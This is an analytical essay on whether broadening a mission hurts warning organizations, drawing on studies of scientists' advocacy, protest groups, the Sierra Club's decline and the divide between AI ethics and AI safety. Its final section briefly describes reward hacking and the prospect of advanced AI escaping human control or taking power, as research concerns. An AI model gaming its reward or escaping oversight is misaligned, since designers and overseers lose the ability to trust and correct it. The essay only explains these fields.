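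Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, and the personal anecdote may have made the professor likeable regardless of his advocacy. People judge scientists who call themselves activists less favourably. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two experiments with profiles of climate scientists. In the first, 491 people considered a conventional activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical than a scientist who only communicated with the public, but found the activist no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people made similar judgements about a scientist who took part in civil disobedience, compared with one who only taught and did research.

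In principle, most people accept advocacy by scientists or at least don't object to it. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. On a five-point scale, respondents rated scientists' competence at 4.02 on average, their integrity at 3.58 and their benevolence at 3.55. They doubted scientists' motives more than their knowledge, and a puzzling new warning would increase those doubts about motives.

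### Taking a party's side

Credibility falls much more when experts reveal their party. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed each of 1,704 Americans five profiles of fictional academics. They randomly varied each academic's gender, field, seniority and university, and conveyed political views through a Twitter biography and a real post. Participants rated each academic's credibility from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower or higher each political profile was rated than a neutral one.

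| Academic's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Little difference | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Little difference | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Democrats gave hardly any extra credit to academics on their own side, and Republicans gave a little to moderates. Academics who took a side therefore lost far more trust among opponents than they gained among supporters. The larger penalty for strong Republicans is harder to interpret because the posts were real, and the strong Republican's post may have been more extreme or less plausible than the strong Democrat's.

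Alabrese and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 2,000 more Americans and got nearly the same results. They also ran it with 135 journalists from various countries, who rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic academics 5% less credible. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones rated Democratic academics as less credible instead. Organizations that warn of catastrophe rely heavily on journalists to reach the public, so a similar penalty could reduce their news coverage as well as their credibility.

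Zhang's experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden is the only one of these to test an organization. It also allows a rough check of the trust-updating model, because Zhang asked participants, before showing them the message, how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. If the endorsement taught Trump supporters something about the journal's motives, it should have lowered trust most among those who had not expected it. Their trust did fall two to three times as far as that of Trump supporters who were certain *Nature* had endorsed someone. Those who were certain still lost some trust, perhaps because the message reminded them of the endorsement or because they had not known which candidate the journal had chosen.

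Earlier research that van Sebille and colleagues discuss similarly found that a persuasive tone lowered trust in scientists because it clashed with what people expected of them, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. An organization that announces broad aims at the start, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did in 1968, may therefore lose less trust when it takes up a new cause than one that spent sixty years talking about a single danger.

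Zhang found less support for the model's prediction that distrust spreads to other subjects. Everyone in the study saw a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were hardly less likely to accept this than those who had not. The estimated drop was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a drop of about 0.16 to a slight rise.

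One explanation is that most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before. New COVID variants were a newer subject, and Trump supporters did turn away from *Nature*'s articles about them. If so, an organization that loses trust would keep most of its influence on questions people consider settled but lose it on new ones. That would be a problem for an organization whose job is to warn of dangers people haven't yet noticed.

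Zhang also found almost no evidence that the journal's endorsement changed anyone's view of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic, and could rule out an average shift of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Findings like these support the argument in *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), a research ethics paper, that scientists should generally stay out of politics and that institutions should require an ethics review before political engagement. But Zhang places an endorsement near the top of Donner's scale of advocacy, well above the policy recommendations that Kotcher and colleagues tested.

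The party penalty may also be smaller outside the United States. In 41 of the countries they surveyed, Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between people's left–right political position and their trust in scientists.

### Speaking on a new subject

There is much less direct evidence on widening itself. The closest thing to a test is a side calculation by Alabrese and colleagues. They assigned fields at random, so some academics posted about their own field and others did not. For example, the strong Republican's post was about medicine, but its supposed author might work in medicine or in the humanities. Participants found the academics no more or less credible when field and subject matched. Seniority and a prestigious university generally did raise credibility.

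Alabrese and colleagues did not set out to test expertise, and they used only four very broad fields, one of which combined science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The political content of the posts may also have distracted participants from everything else. Taken at face value, the results mean that people look at a scientist's rank and politics and pay little attention to whether the scientist has studied the matter in question. An organization of eminent professors that warns of catastrophe could then take up almost any subject without seeming less competent.

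Other experts probably care more than the public does about whether someone speaks outside their field. When the same researchers surveyed 128 scientists, the scientists considered it more acceptable to express political opinions within one's own field than outside it. They expected speaking within the field to help a scientist's reputation slightly and speaking outside it to harm it mildly, though the two ranges overlapped a good deal. They also overestimated how harshly the public would judge scientists who express political opinions. The survey measured what scientists expect, so it doesn't show how they would treat a colleague or an organization that strayed. But it suggests that widening its mission could damage an organization's standing among specialists while most of the public saw nothing wrong.

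van Sebille and colleagues came across the issue by accident. In the version of their article that advocated greener gardens, the professor of ecology and climate also recommended financial aid for gardeners, which is a question of economic policy. They realized afterwards that this might have cost him some credibility. His ratings were higher anyway, but everyone who read the recommendation also read his anecdote and his appeal, so nobody can tell what the trespass did by itself.

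A new subject can also make an expert look partisan. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* tested whether a scientist who discusses the risks of marijuana seems more conservative, and one who discusses climate change seems more liberal, than one who discusses flu or severe weather. The choice of issue affected how people saw the scientist's politics and credibility.

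Another experiment by Alabrese and colleagues used only economists, so the experts' field did not vary. Sharing research that suited Democratic views made economists more credible to Democrats and less credible to Republicans, even when nothing indicated the economists' party. A nuclear group that began publishing sound work on climate change might therefore lose some Republican readers before it recommended any policy.

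Research on individual scientists may be a poor guide to organizations. A professor who comments briefly on a new subject still works mainly in the old one, but an organization that adds a programme has committed staff and money to it. That commitment is stronger evidence of its priorities, and the organization can also hire people who know the subject. Cologna and colleagues asked only about scientists in general, and they say future surveys should examine what difference a scientist's expertise in a policy issue makes.

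A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could describe the same warning organization to all participants, tell a random half that it now also warns of a new harm, and ask everyone how much they believe its original warning. The descriptions would not mention any policy or politician. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is fewer in total than Zhang recruited, though separate results for each political party would require more people. They could also tell some participants that the organization had hired specialists in the new subject, to see whether audiences then find it more credible.

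## Do broad organizations do worse than narrow ones?

Experiments on individual scientists can't show what happens to an organization over twenty years. Sociologists have used longer records of protest groups and charities to compare broad organizations with narrow ones. They tracked which groups closed, how many people marched with them, how much money they raised and whether they got what they demanded. This evidence is indirect, because none of these outcomes measures credibility and hardly any of the groups were warning organizations.

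### Specialists, generalists and niches

Organizational ecologists study organizations roughly as biologists study species, asking why some kinds multiply and others die out. Mayer and Fischer (2023), in *Exploring Niche Alteration in Nonprofit Organizations*, describe an organization's niche as both what it can do and the resources it needs. A group that monitors nuclear reactors, for instance, needs engineers, and donors who worry about reactors. Niche width is how many issues an organization covers and how much they differ.

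Ecologists first thought of breadth as a kind of insurance, which has a drawback but can keep an organization from failing. If the public ignores any given issue in half of all years, a group with one issue has a bad year half the time. A group with two issues that rise and fall independently will find both out of favour in only a quarter of years, although it will probably raise less than a specialist when just one of them is in the news. A group that warns of nuclear war has good reason to want this insurance, since public fear of such a war comes and goes.

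Whether a specialist can survive also depends on its competitors. AcaWiki's *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries*, an online summary of a study of protest groups, uses beer to explain what ecologists call resource partitioning. Large brewers compete for drinkers with ordinary tastes, and the biggest tend to win because they can produce each bottle more cheaply. Eventually only a few large brewers are left, all making beer for the same broad public. Small breweries can then make a living from the drinkers who want something different.

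The theory implies that a few giant environmental groups covering every issue would leave room for a small group devoted to one river. If thirty medium-sized groups were competing instead, one of them would probably look after the river already. On this account, neither breadth nor narrowness is always an advantage, and the organization in most danger is one that tries to cover everything without being large enough.

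### Why an audience may pass over a broad group

In a 1999 study of American share prices, the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman gave another reason why breadth might hurt. Investors rely on securities analysts, who usually specialize in one industry. Zuckerman found that a company's shares traded at a lower price when the analysts who specialized in its industries did not cover it. He called this the illegitimacy discount. Companies choose which industries to enter, so his finding is open to some of the same doubts as the diversification discount.

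The discount arises because people choose in two steps. They first decide which candidates belong to the category they want, and then compare those. An official arranging a hearing on missile treaties might begin by listing arms control groups. A group that also works on farming and elections may not come to mind as an arms control group, in which case the official won't consider it, however good its work on missiles is.

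This official doubts neither the group's honesty nor its competence, and would probably believe its testimony. The illegitimacy discount therefore differs from the suspicion about motives that a puzzling new warning can cause. But if officials stop consulting a group on its original subject, it has still lost authority there, and it may never learn why they stopped.

Greta Hsu, Michael Hannan and Özgecan Koçak extended the theory in 2009. They argued that products or sellers spanning several categories do worse because audiences find them harder to make sense of and because producers who spread their effort get worse at serving each audience. They found support for both explanations in data on American films and eBay auctions.

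A warning organization needs different remedies for these two problems. Hiring climate scientists can improve a nuclear group's climate reports, but it doesn't help an official who no longer knows what the group is for. A separately named team might help that official, as the Nuclear Information Project does at the Federation of American Scientists.

### Which groups survive

Broad environmental groups seem to do worse than narrow ones. Olzak and Johnson (2018), in *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*, followed such groups over time and found that those spanning several distant issues were significantly more likely to disband than more specialized ones. They argue that a distinct niche makes an organization's purpose clearer. Larger and more complex groups also survived better, while younger ones were more likely to close. Since large groups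 can take on more issues, a comparison that ignored size would make breadth look safer than it is.

However, some of these groups may have added distant issues because they were already failing, in which case a clear purpose might have done little to save them.

Soule and King (2008) found nearly the opposite in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a study of protest organizations in the peace, women's and environmental movements. Competition pushed these groups to specialize in their goals and tactics, but specialized groups were less likely to survive unless a few organizations dominated the movement.

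According to AcaWiki, the data came from *New York Times* reports of protests between 1960 and 1986, and covered groups active in New York State. King and Soule measured dominance with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of each group's share of activity. The index is 0.25 for four equal groups, and 0.52 if one group has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each. Specialists did better when the index was high, as the theory of resource partitioning predicts.

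The two studies could be reconciled if a few very large organizations dominated the environmental movement in the years that Olzak and Johnson examined. King and Soule's exception would then apply, and both studies would predict that specialists survive. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

The difference may also come from the measurements. King and Soule identified groups through their participation in protests, so a group that switched from marching to lobbying could look as if it had disbanded. A group that appeared at only one protest also had little chance to show a wide range of goals, which would make short-lived groups look specialized. King and Soule's measure of how active each group was may have removed some of this bias. The study of environmental groups is probably the better guide for a warning organization, which may never hold a march.

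### One demand or several

Survival is a poor measure of whether anybody acts on what an organization wants. Piazza and Wang (2020), in *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, used an outcome that is easier to interpret, whether a utility cancelled a planned nuclear reactor. They found that protests between 1960 and 1995 were more likely to succeed when their demands were more specialized.

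An earlier version of the work, a chapter in *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (Piazza 2016), explains the method. The chapter covers 241 proposed American reactors, about 48% of which were cancelled after approval. Piazza and Wang matched each of 341 protests against nuclear power reported in the *New York Times* with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles, which produced 1,169 pairs. Researchers on an earlier project had coded up to four demands for each protest from a list of 170, so a protest could have up to three demands unrelated to nuclear power.

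Piazza and Wang then followed each pair from the day of the protest until the utility either cancelled the reactor or connected it to the grid. They modelled these as competing outcomes, since a finished reactor can no longer be cancelled. They found that protests with more non-nuclear demands led to fewer cancellations, even after allowing for distance, violence, the number of participants and how prominently the newspaper had reported the event. Combining tactics, such as a march and a lawsuit, made cancellation more likely, especially when the protest kept to nuclear power.

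They attribute the result mainly to limited attention. A community can only think about so many problems at once, and each added demand takes some attention away from the reactor. Consistent with this explanation, protests also did worse when other protests nearby had recently raised many different issues.

Piazza mentions another explanation that matters more for warning organizations. Some activists wanted to oppose only the reactors, as the Clamshell Alliance did, while others wanted to link that opposition to socialism, workers' rights or gay rights. When activists made those links, industry representatives questioned the movement's real purpose and portrayed its members as idealists rather than concerned neighbours. The extra causes let the industry attack the protesters' honesty without answering them about safety. Piazza and Wang didn't test how often this happened or whether the public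 believed the attacks.

The study has some weaknesses. One reactor can appear in many pairs, so the 1,169 pairs contain less evidence than 1,169 independent pairs would. Piazza does not list the calendar year among the controls, although utilities cancelled almost no reactors in the early 1970s and more than ten a year in the early 1980s. If protesters raised more side issues in the years when utilities were confident, those issues would look harmful even if they made no difference. A control for earlier cancellations nearby would account for only part of this.

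Piazza and Wang tried to rule out hidden differences between reactors by using the length of a newspaper article to predict how many demands it would report. This works only if article length has no other connection with whether a reactor was cancelled. That is hard to believe, because newspapers write longer articles about more important protests.

### Crowds and money

Broad groups are better at bringing people to demonstrations. *Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) examines hybrid organizations, whose identities span two or more movements or issues, in the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hybrid groups brought significantly more people to demonstrations than other antiwar groups did. They also held more central positions in the networks that link organizations reaching the same activists. People who had been active in other movements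 were more likely than others to join hybrid groups.

Heaney and Rojas looked for an illegitimacy discount, a penalty for organizations that don't fit a single category, and found none. But they studied activists, many of whom already belong to several movements. Activists may understand a group that combines feminism and peace more easily than an official who deals with only one of those subjects would. A hybrid group's energy and contacts could also explain both why it took on several causes and why it drew a large turnout.

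One of the best-known hybrids was Code Pink, which organized women against the Iraq war. Goss and Heaney compare it with the Million Mom March, which organized mothers for gun control. Both groups drew on the idea of women as mothers, on equality between the sexes and on feminine expression. They mobilized women when other women's groups were struggling to. But Goss and Heaney chose two organizations that had succeeded, so their study can't show how many similar hybrids attracted nobody.

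Mayer and Fischer's findings on nonprofits also seem to support changing niches. They tested whether nonprofits change their niches to gain resources, and found that a changed niche predicted higher total revenue. Contributions and income from services also rose on average, though this depended on the measure used. The nonprofits most likely to change were younger, larger and more dependent on a few sources of income.

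This finding does not show that widening helps. Mayer and Fischer measured a nonprofit's niche by its code in the standard American classification of charities. A charity that replaces one subject with another, as the March of Dimes eventually did, changes its niche without becoming broader. The money may also have prompted the change, if a charity moved into a new subject to get a large grant.

### A varied movement of specialized groups

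A movement can cover many subjects even if each of its organizations covers only one. Olzak and Ryo (2007) studied variety across a whole movement in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, using records of 292 national Black organizations from 1955 to 1988. Together, these organizations had 23 kinds of goal, from ending discrimination to promoting Black culture, and 51 kinds of activity.

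Olzak and Ryo measured variety with the Simpson index:

S = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the proportion of organizations in each category, summed over all categories. The index is the chance that two organizations picked at random have different goals. For ten organizations, it is zero if they all share one goal and 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9 if each has a different goal, even though each organization still pursues only one.

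More varied goals in one year predicted more protests the next year. Olzak and Ryo estimated that a rise of 0.01 in the index went with about twice as many protests. More varied tactics had no clear effect on protest, but they predicted a larger budget for the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which Olzak and Ryo used as a sign of success with the government. More varied goals had no clear effect on that budget.

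The researchers suggest that new goals attract new kinds of people, while policymakers respond more to the mix of lobbying, litigation and other activities. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They had predicted that variety in goals and variety in activities would each increase both protest and the budget, and two of these four predictions held. The protest estimate also comes from a model with nine explanatory variables and 34 yearly observations, which is very little data for so many variables. More protest in one year also predicted more varied goals the next, so protest and variety probably encouraged each other.

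As the number of organizations grew, their goals became more varied until there were about 127, and their tactics until there were about 108. Beyond those points, variety declined as the number kept growing, which Olzak and Ryo attribute to competition.

Specialized organizations may also work together better than rival ones would. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky, 2007) reports on 31 interviews with founders and leaders of 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations in Chicago. One group took test cases to court, another lobbied the state legislature, and others ran support groups or protested against violence. The activists disagreed about priorities but thought that reform needed all these skills and that no single organization could supply them. Levitsky concludes that specialization helped create a shared identity because each group had to rely on the others.

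Her evidence comes from interviews with the activists themselves, so it cannot show whether legislators or the public saw a united movement. She also chose organizations that were well known for a particular approach, which probably left out groups that had tried to do everything. Still, she describes a real alternative to widening. A group that worries about a second danger can send people to an organization that already specializes in it.

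One of Levitsky's specialists was the Lesbian and Gay Rights Project, a small team within the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, whose mission was much broader. Chicago activists evidently still knew what the project did. A broad organization may therefore avoid some of the illegitimacy discount if the people who need its help deal with a recognizable team.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who has to respond for an organization to succeed.

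| Outcome | Who has to respond | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of environmental groups | Mainly donors and members | Groups with many distant issues were likelier to disband |
| Survival of protest groups | Activists | Specialists did worse, unless a few groups dominated |
| Cancellation of a reactor | A utility, under public pressure | Extra demands hurt |
| Turnout at antiwar demonstrations | Activists, often from other movements | Hybrid groups did better |
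| Nonprofits' revenue | Donors, funders and clients | A changed niche predicted more money |
| Civil rights protest | Activists and local communities | Varied goals across the movement helped |
| Civil rights commission's budget | The federal government | Varied tactics helped, and varied goals made no clear difference |

Broad protests tend to attract more activists because they give more people a reason to come. But a utility or a government has to decide what to do about a particular demand, and other demands make that decision harder. Piazza and Wang accept that there is a trade-off, in which broad protests may recruit more people but narrow ones seem more likely to have their demands met.

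Widening the mission is a worse trade-off for warning organizations than for protest movements. A wider mission may bring a movement a large enough crowd to make up for its less focused message. An organization of forty experts doesn't draw crowds, though it could still gain donors and perhaps new experts.

The distance between issues matters as well as their number. A common measure of distance is how often organizations combine two issues. Suppose 100 groups work on air pollution, water pollution or both, and 40 work on both. The overlap is 0.4 and the distance is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If only two of 100 groups that work on air pollution or immigration work on both, the distance is 0.98. A group that works on air and water pollution therefore has a much narrower niche than one that works on air pollution and immigration, though each has two issues.

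Simply counting demands ignores how closely related they are. In the reactor study, a protest that also opposed nuclear weapons would score the same as one that also demanded gay rights, although few people would find the first combination odd. If the distance between demands confuses an audience, a closely related demand probably does less harm than the study's average, and a remote one does more.

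Distance measured in this way can shrink over time. The first nuclear group to take up climate change looks strange, but by the tenth, people expect nuclear groups to do it. The first groups should therefore face the largest discount, and later ones should benefit from their example. A study that compared organizations at a single point in time would miss this change.

Three of these studies also depend on what the *New York Times* chose to report. Its editors may have ignored protests whose purpose they couldn't easily describe. If so, the data include only the broad protests that got noticed anyway, and the studies underestimate the harm done by breadth. However, Piazza and Wang compared the *Times* with local newspapers and found no protests linked to the reactors they studied that the *Times* had missed.

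### The Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, a mass-membership American environmental group, shows how hard it is to find the cause of a decline even with good data. In 2017 its executive director, Michael Brune, urged it to take on more causes. According to the Utah newspaper Deseret News, he argued that the club couldn't defend the environment from inside "a big, green box". He said, for example, that companies free to cut wages would also dump mining waste in streams, and that border walls kept out wildlife as well as people.

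Some of the club's later positions were much less related to the environment. In 2020 it called for reparations for slavery and for defunding the police. That summer Brune publicly distanced the club from its founder, John Muir, over derogatory comments Muir had made about Black and Indigenous people. Aaron Mair, the first Black president of the club's board, wrote an article defending Muir, which the club refused to publish. When he published it elsewhere in 2021, the club censured him.

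By November 2025 the Sierra Club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, Fahrenthold and Brown reported in the *New York Times* (*The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, 2025). It had laid off staff three times since 2022 while facing a projected deficit of $40 million. Its federal campaign donations fell from $3.6 million during the 2020 election to nothing in 2024. Earlier in 2025 the board had fired Brune's successor, Ben Jealous.

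Fahrenthold and Brown blame the wider agenda and the internal conflict that followed. Their best evidence is a survey of dues-paying members from late 2020, which the Deseret News article also describes. Members still ranked climate change as their first priority, and racism tied for last. More than half worried that the shift would detract from the club's core mission and alienate conservatives, so the club had a clear warning before much of the decline. But the survey covered current members and didn't show how many of them would leave.

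The 60% figure needs some care. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?*, a post on an environmental law blog, quotes the report's separate figures for casual supporters and dues-paying members. The number of supporters had fallen to 1.5 million by August 2025, but dues-paying membership was down only 27% since the start of 2021. Dues-paying members probably knew more about the club's new positions than people who had once signed a petition, so if anger at those positions had been the main cause of the decline, they might have been expected to leave at least as fast. This suggests that many supporters had simply lost interest, though it is weak evidence because the two declines are measured from different dates.

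Donations to the Sierra Club, as to many groups that opposed Donald Trump, poured in during his first term, so some decline in support was likely once he left office. His victory in 2024 offers a rough test of whether this explains the whole decline. If it did, supporters should have come back, but their number fell in the month after the election, and the club told the *Times* that it had seen no direct "Trump bump" this time. However, the club had reduced its efforts to recruit casual supporters in 2023, after most of the decline, which would have weakened any recovery. Figures from environmental groups that kept to the environment would help to show whether people were tired of giving or had turned away from the Sierra Club in particular.

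Leadership turmoil explains less of the early damage. When Jealous arrived in January 2023, partly to fix the club's overspending, the club had already exhausted its finances and lost most of the supporters it would lose. His conflict with staff and the board may have made recovery harder. He has filed a complaint alleging that his dismissal was racially motivated. The quarrel over Muir came earlier, but it is hard to count as a separate cause because it grew out of the wider agenda.

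The deficit had other causes. Labour costs doubled between 2016 and 2024 because of higher salaries, health care and new hiring. Jim Dougherty, a director of the club, objected that the 2019 budget assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time staff to equity work and two to protecting the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. He was comparing an organization-wide programme with a single campaign. Most of the 108 were also existing employees whose duties had changed, so they can't account for much of the rise in costs. His complaint is better evidence that equity work took staff time from other work.

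Legal Planet blames staff who were further to the left than the club's founders and funders, and who pushed one another towards more extreme positions. Younger employees may well have wanted the change, but the leaders seem to have taken part willingly. The executive director had argued for the change in public, and Dougherty said no other board member shared his objection to the budget.

The Sierra Club wrote that the *Times* article "couldn't be more wrong" and that its mission had stayed constant. It described that mission as access to clean air, clean water, affordable clean energy and public lands. This public description included only environmental aims and left out the causes the club had spent eight years adding, though its leaders still defended the broader agenda to the *Times*. The club's response also didn't address the membership figures.

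None of these figures shows that people stopped believing the club about coal or clean water. Its clearest losses were money, supporters and staff time, which a membership group needs to pressure politicians. There is little sign that new allies replaced the supporters it lost. Fahrenthold told one reader, an anti-abortion hunter who no longer felt at home in the club, that a shift meant to broaden its coalition had narrowed it.

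The Sierra Club already had a less risky way to work on jobs, through the BlueGreen Alliance. A member who cared only about forests could ignore the alliance, but it was harder to ignore the club's own call to defund the police.

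## The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers who warn about AI disagree about which dangers their field exists to prevent, a more basic dispute than the Sierra Club's over how many causes one organization should take on. The AI ethics community concentrates on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the abuse of workers. The AI safety community concentrates on loss of control over advanced AI and on its catastrophic misuse. Each has accused the other of drawing attention away from what matters most. An AI safety group that takes on a present harm is therefore entering a field where some established experts already distrust it.

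### How the two communities formed

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a future AI far more intelligent than people could escape human control. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a list of engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The field drew many recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement.

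AI ethics grew out of the study of technology in society. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's rise to when systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. In 2018, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software mistook the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The Ford and MacArthur foundations became major funders of the field.

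By 2018 ethics researchers had two conferences of their own, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety researchers put much of their work online as preprints and blog posts.

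The two communities also rely on different evidence. An ethics researcher can audit a product and show whom it has harmed, while a safety researcher often has to argue from theory, or from experiments on today's models, about something that hasn't happened yet. In Scientific American in 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna complained that many papers from company labs were junk science that outsiders could not reproduce. Their examples included Microsoft's claim to have found signs of intelligence in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The demand for reproducible work is fair, but a rule that counted only harms already done would exclude nearly every warning of catastrophe, including the doctors' warnings about nuclear war.

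These two descriptions are stereotypes, and plenty of researchers fit neither. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) says the main disagreement is arguably over probability. Safety researchers generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build AI that people cannot control, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. Safety researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

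Some of the bitterness goes back to December 2020, when Gebru left Google in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper compares such models to parrots that string words together without understanding them. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters had signed a letter of protest. Some ethics researchers resent that technology companies punished people for pointing out present harms and later funded AI safety.

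### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter covered both present and future harms. Its opening questions move from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might replace people and the loss of control of civilization. Its proposals included watermarks for synthetic media, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Stochastic Parrots paper comes first in the letter's list of supporting research, which is in alphabetical order.

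Four of the people who wrote that paper, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied nine days later. They agreed with some of the proposals, including watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a longer passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame machines for what companies do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* backed their reply and called for rules based on people's rights.

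They also distrusted the institute, which they described as longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring current harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. Fake early signatures, including one in Xi Jinping's name, added to the distrust.

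In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors did not object to the letter widening its concerns to include propaganda and jobs. They objected to its claims about digital minds and to the people making those claims. Still, the episode suggests that adding present harms to a warning of catastrophe does little to win over experts who already doubt the organization's motives, and they may even see the addition as an attempt to hide those motives.

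The broad wording did attract people with other concerns. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed or sent questionnaires to 37 signatories, and reported in Communications of the ACM that many were not mainly worried about extinction and neither expected nor wanted a pause. They signed because they thought companies were releasing AI too fast. All of them worried about how quickly it would displace jobs. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures, so the 37 people who agreed to answer questions are a tiny and probably unusual sample, but their answers show that not everyone signed because of the extinction argument.

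On 30 May the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach and issued a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. Because the statement proposed no policies and mentioned no present harms, people who disagreed on other questions had little to object to.

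The narrow statement did not satisfy the critics either. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Within three months, a broad letter and a very narrow statement had drawn almost the same complaint. The critics evidently cared less about how many harms a warning listed than about whether extinction was one of them and whether the people warning about it were also building the technology.

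### What ethics researchers object to

Many ethics researchers believe that the safety community took over their field. They had spent years documenting harm to particular people, with little money and at some risk to their careers, when a better organized and better connected group told governments that the real danger was something else. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the safety community "hijacked" the conversation, recruited students more effectively and placed sympathetic people in influential positions.

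Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. If the word refers only to extinction, an arrest caused by a faulty face match does not count as a safety problem. Ethics researchers also think that warnings about the distant future suit technology companies, since a firm that talks about superintelligence can look responsible without changing the products it sells today.

Safety researchers have a good answer to the charge that their field takes money from AI ethics. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, and would probably never have supported work on biased lending. If so, AI ethics loses nothing when that donor funds AI safety. And if the risk of catastrophe is real, diverting some money to reduce it would be justified. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to blame the divide only on financial interests and competition,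 though both contribute.

Their answer is weaker on vocabulary. Two communities can draw on separate donors, but they cannot both decide what officials understand by "AI safety". Governments have since broadened and narrowed the term for their own purposes. Neither community invented it, as engineers were studying the safety of complex systems decades earlier.

Some critics go further and trace the safety community's ideas through transhumanism and related movements back to eugenics. Safety researchers say this unfairly lumps distinct ideas together. Even an accurate history of the ideas would not settle whether people can keep control of a machine more capable than they are.

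### What safety researchers object to

Safety researchers have the reverse complaint, that a long list giving every harm equal space obscures the one nobody could undo. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool, a court can compensate the applicants, and engineers can learn from the mistake. If AI kills everyone or permanently takes power, nobody will be able to repair the damage.

*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the *Nature* editorial, appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 800,000, which would justify a great deal of attention. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected number is less than one. The principle is sound, but the two communities mostly disagree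 about which probability is closer to the truth, and the principle can't settle that.

Long lists also carry a tactical risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that opponents of a five-part warning tend to attack the weakest part and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. A commenter on the post argued more carefully that halting the development of dangerous AI would also give society time to deal with racist or economically disruptive systems, but that fixing those systems one fault at a time could persuade people that it is safe to keep building.

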